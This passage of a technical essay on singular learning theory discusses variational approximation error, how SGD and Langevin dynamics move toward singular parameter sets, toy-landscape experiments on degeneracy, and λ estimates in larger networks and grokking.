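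In larger models, the mean-field approximation itself can have a large error. In *Variational Approximation Error in Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Hayashi (2018) studied a model that writes a matrix of expected counts as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. Other researchers had already derived its variational coefficient, which multiplies ln n in the variational free energy. Hayashi found an upper bound on λ, and subtracting this bound from the variational coefficient gives a lower bound on the error.

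For example, suppose we fit a model with five components and exponential priors on its entries to 10 × 10 matrices generated from three components. The model has 100 parameters, and its variational coefficient is 50, the same as for a regular model of that size. By Hayashi's bound, the true λ is at most 38.5. The variational free energy therefore exceeds the exact one by at least 11.5 ln n plus a bounded term. When n is 1,000, the 11.5 ln n term is about 79.

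*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) notes that the coefficient of ln n generally differs between the variational and exact free energies in singular models. This difference need not make predictions worse. In exact Bayes, λ determines both the free energy and the excess prediction loss. Wei and Lau (2023), in *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*, point out that a variational approximation instead has separate coefficients for its free energy and its prediction loss. A method can therefore have a nearly optimal free energy and still predict badly, or the reverse.

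Linear neural networks provide examples of both. *Variational Bayes Solution of Linear Neural Networks and Its Generalization Performance* (Nakajima and Watanabe, 2007) showed that for large n, the variational solution in a three-layer linear network shrinks each component and sets the weakest to zero. According to Wei and Lau's summary, whether the prediction coefficient lies above or below the free-energy coefficient depends on the size of the network and the number of components in the data. Even in these simple networks, we therefore can't tell from the slope of a training loss curve how well an approximate belief matches the posterior.

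The problem can persist even when the true parameters are away from a crossing. Wei and Lau plotted the posterior of a two-parameter network whose true parameters were both nonzero, and therefore not at a singularity. The posterior was still far from Gaussian after 5,000 observations.

### How SGD moves along a ridge

Along a ridge of Model B, the average loss is flat and its gradient is zero. Gradient noise still moves SGD along it, through a second-order effect. Write g = x(y − abx). One step of SGD changes a to a + ηbg and b to b + ηag. Squaring and subtracting gives

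new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) × old (a² − b²)

This holds exactly at every step. Near a ridge, g² averages about 1, so the difference between a² and b² shrinks by a fraction of about η² per step. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.01, the difference typically falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps and 0.00005 after 100,000. Since ab is also close to zero, SGD ends up at the crossing.

The posterior also moves towards the crossing, but slowly. After 10,000 observations, half of its probability is still where |a| > 0.1, and that share falls only logarithmically. SGD with a constant learning rate instead approaches the crossing exponentially. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the sum of η² is finite and SGD stops partway. How close SGD gets therefore depends more on the learning-rate schedule than on the number of observations.

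Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general version of this effect in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*. In Model B, multiplying a by a constant and dividing b by the same constant leaves all predictions unchanged. For a broad class of such symmetries, they showed that gradient noise moves the parameters systematically along the flat direction towards a unique point. This gives the sampling view a mechanism it had lacked, at least for these symmetries. But the parameters move to where the noise balances, and the posterior may have most of its probability elsewhere.

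Langevin dynamics is closer to the posterior, which can be its stationary distribution. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derived how such a process should move along the best parameters when the loss dominates the noise. Near the a-axis in Model B, b fluctuates quickly in a valley whose walls get steeper as |a| grows. The average loss from these fluctuations is the same for every a, but its slope still pushes a inwards. The result is

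da = −(1/a) dt + √2 dB

where dB is standard random noise. The inward pull grows without limit near the crossing. By this equation, a process that starts at distance 1 has reached the crossing by time t with probability exp(−1/(4t)), or 78 per cent by t = 1 and 98 per cent by t = 10. It then stays there.

In general, Larsson's process moves to increasingly singular sets and ends in the most singular one it can reach through the best parameters. This is the clearest mathematical support so far for the idea that noisy training finds the places favoured by singular learning theory, but it has three important limitations. Larsson identifies a candidate for the limiting process but doesn't prove convergence to it. The calculation uses a fixed dataset, while the theory of λ concerns growing data. It also assumes equal noise in all directions, and Larsson notes that the methods do not immediately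 cover noise proportional to the curvature, as in SGD.

### Experiments on toy landscapes

Curvature-dependent noise can prevent SGD from reaching the most singular point. Corlouer (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, trained models of the form y = Q(w)x + noise, where Q is a polynomial in one or two parameters and the correct output is zero. The expected excess loss is then proportional to Q². In two of the experiments, 1,000 runs started at random points and took 5,000 steps on these losses:

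| Loss | λ on the line w₁ = 0 | λ at the origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁² | 1/2 | 1/3 | SGD drifts along the line towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)² w₁⁴ | 1/4 | 1/4, multiplicity 2 | SGD stops on the line |

The table uses the standard definition of λ because the formula in the post omits a factor of 1/2. On the line in the first case, the slope of Q in the direction of w₁ is w₂², so noise keeps pushing the run off the line. Off the line, the gradient has a component towards the origin, so the run zigzags along the line towards the origin and slows down as it gets closer. In the second case, the slope of Q is zero everywhere on the line, so both the gradient and its noise are zero there.

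A Gaussian filter would also be stuck in the second case. Its precision grows by the square of the slope of Q, which is zero on that line, so neither its estimate nor its precision would change. Any method that relies only on first derivatives at the current estimate has this problem.

Corlouer contrasts the stuck runs with the posterior, which becomes more concentrated around the origin as data accumulate. The contrast is real but smaller than it first appears, because in the second case the line and the origin have the same λ and differ only in multiplicity. The posterior along the line is proportional to 1/|w₂|, as in Model B, so it concentrates only logarithmically. In the first case it is proportional to 1/w₂² and concentrates much faster. SGD therefore moved only in the case where the posterior concentrates quickly, but two examples can't establish a rule.

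The experiments with one parameter are harder to interpret. On the loss (w + 1.8)²(w − 1.8)⁴, with a learning rate of 0.01, almost all of 10,000 runs left the ordinary minimum at −1.8 for the flatter one at 1.8 within 500 steps. They may have escaped because the steps were nearly too large for the ordinary minimum. With the loss as the post defines it, the curvature there is about 168, so plain gradient descent becomes unstable at a learning rate of 0.012. When both minima were degenerate, with sixth and fourth powers, no run crossed from the less degenerate one to the more degenerate one.

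*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior* makes a similar comparison on a more familiar statistical model. The data are 200 draws from an equal mixture of two Gaussians centred at 0 and 0.3. The unknown parameters are the share a of the second Gaussian and its centre b. If either is zero, the other has no effect, so the geometry resembles Model B's. SGD ran for 300,000 steps at the constant learning rate that makes its distribution match the posterior in a regular model.

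| | Share a | Centre b |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.485 | 0.144 |
| Mean of SGD | 0.308 | 0.200 |
| Mean of the posterior | 0.342 | 0.238 |

The mean of SGD was much closer to the posterior mean than to the maximum likelihood estimate, where the usual Gaussian theory would center it. The SGD distribution and the posterior still had visibly different shapes. The page also reports that the Gaussian theory predicts variances about ten times too large, but the formula on the page leaves out the learning rate, which was 0.1, and restoring it removes most of that discrepancy. The shift in the mean is better evidence that the Gaussian theory fails here, because it doesn't depend on the formula.

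### Degeneracy in larger networks

How much these models matter for a real network depends on the kind of degeneracy the network has. A smooth valley with steep sides is fairly harmless, because a Gaussian filter can keep its prior variance along the valley and gain precision across it, as it does on one ridge of Model B. Crossings and places where the curvature vanishes are much worse.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) calculates λ for networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. Each hidden unit has a scaling symmetry like the one in Model B. If all the units are active and their weights are in general position, each symmetry lowers λ by only 1/2. A network with 22 inputs, 20 hidden units and 11 outputs has 660 parameters, so λ would be 330 if the model were regular. The 20 symmetries lower it to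 320. λ is much lower where some units are redundant or inactive, which is also where valleys can meet.

Cullen and colleagues used λ to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later begins to generalise. Their estimates of λ during training tracked the start of generalisation. They use λ to rank solutions by how much posterior probability each should receive, and leave the timing of the change to be explained by the training dynamics. They warn against treating training time as sample size, because grokking occurs on a fixed dataset. In single-pass training, training time and sample size increase together, but Model B shows that their effects can still differ enormously.

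Local samplers can recover some of the geometry that a Gaussian belief misses. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested several of them on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, where λ is known exactly. The most accurate was a Langevin sampler that scales each parameter's step as RMSprop does. Existing theory doesn't explain this success. The usual convergence proofs assume that gradients grow no faster than linearly, but in these networks they grow faster, and Langevin samplers with a fixed step size can then diverge. In Model A with 10,000 observations and a step size of 0.0001, for example, the sampler's gradient step maps w to w − w³, which is farther from zero than w whenever |w| exceeds about 1.41.

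A sampler of this kind can reuse a fixed dataset to explore the region around one solution, but a single-pass filter must summarise that region in a mean and a covariance matrix before the next observation arrives.
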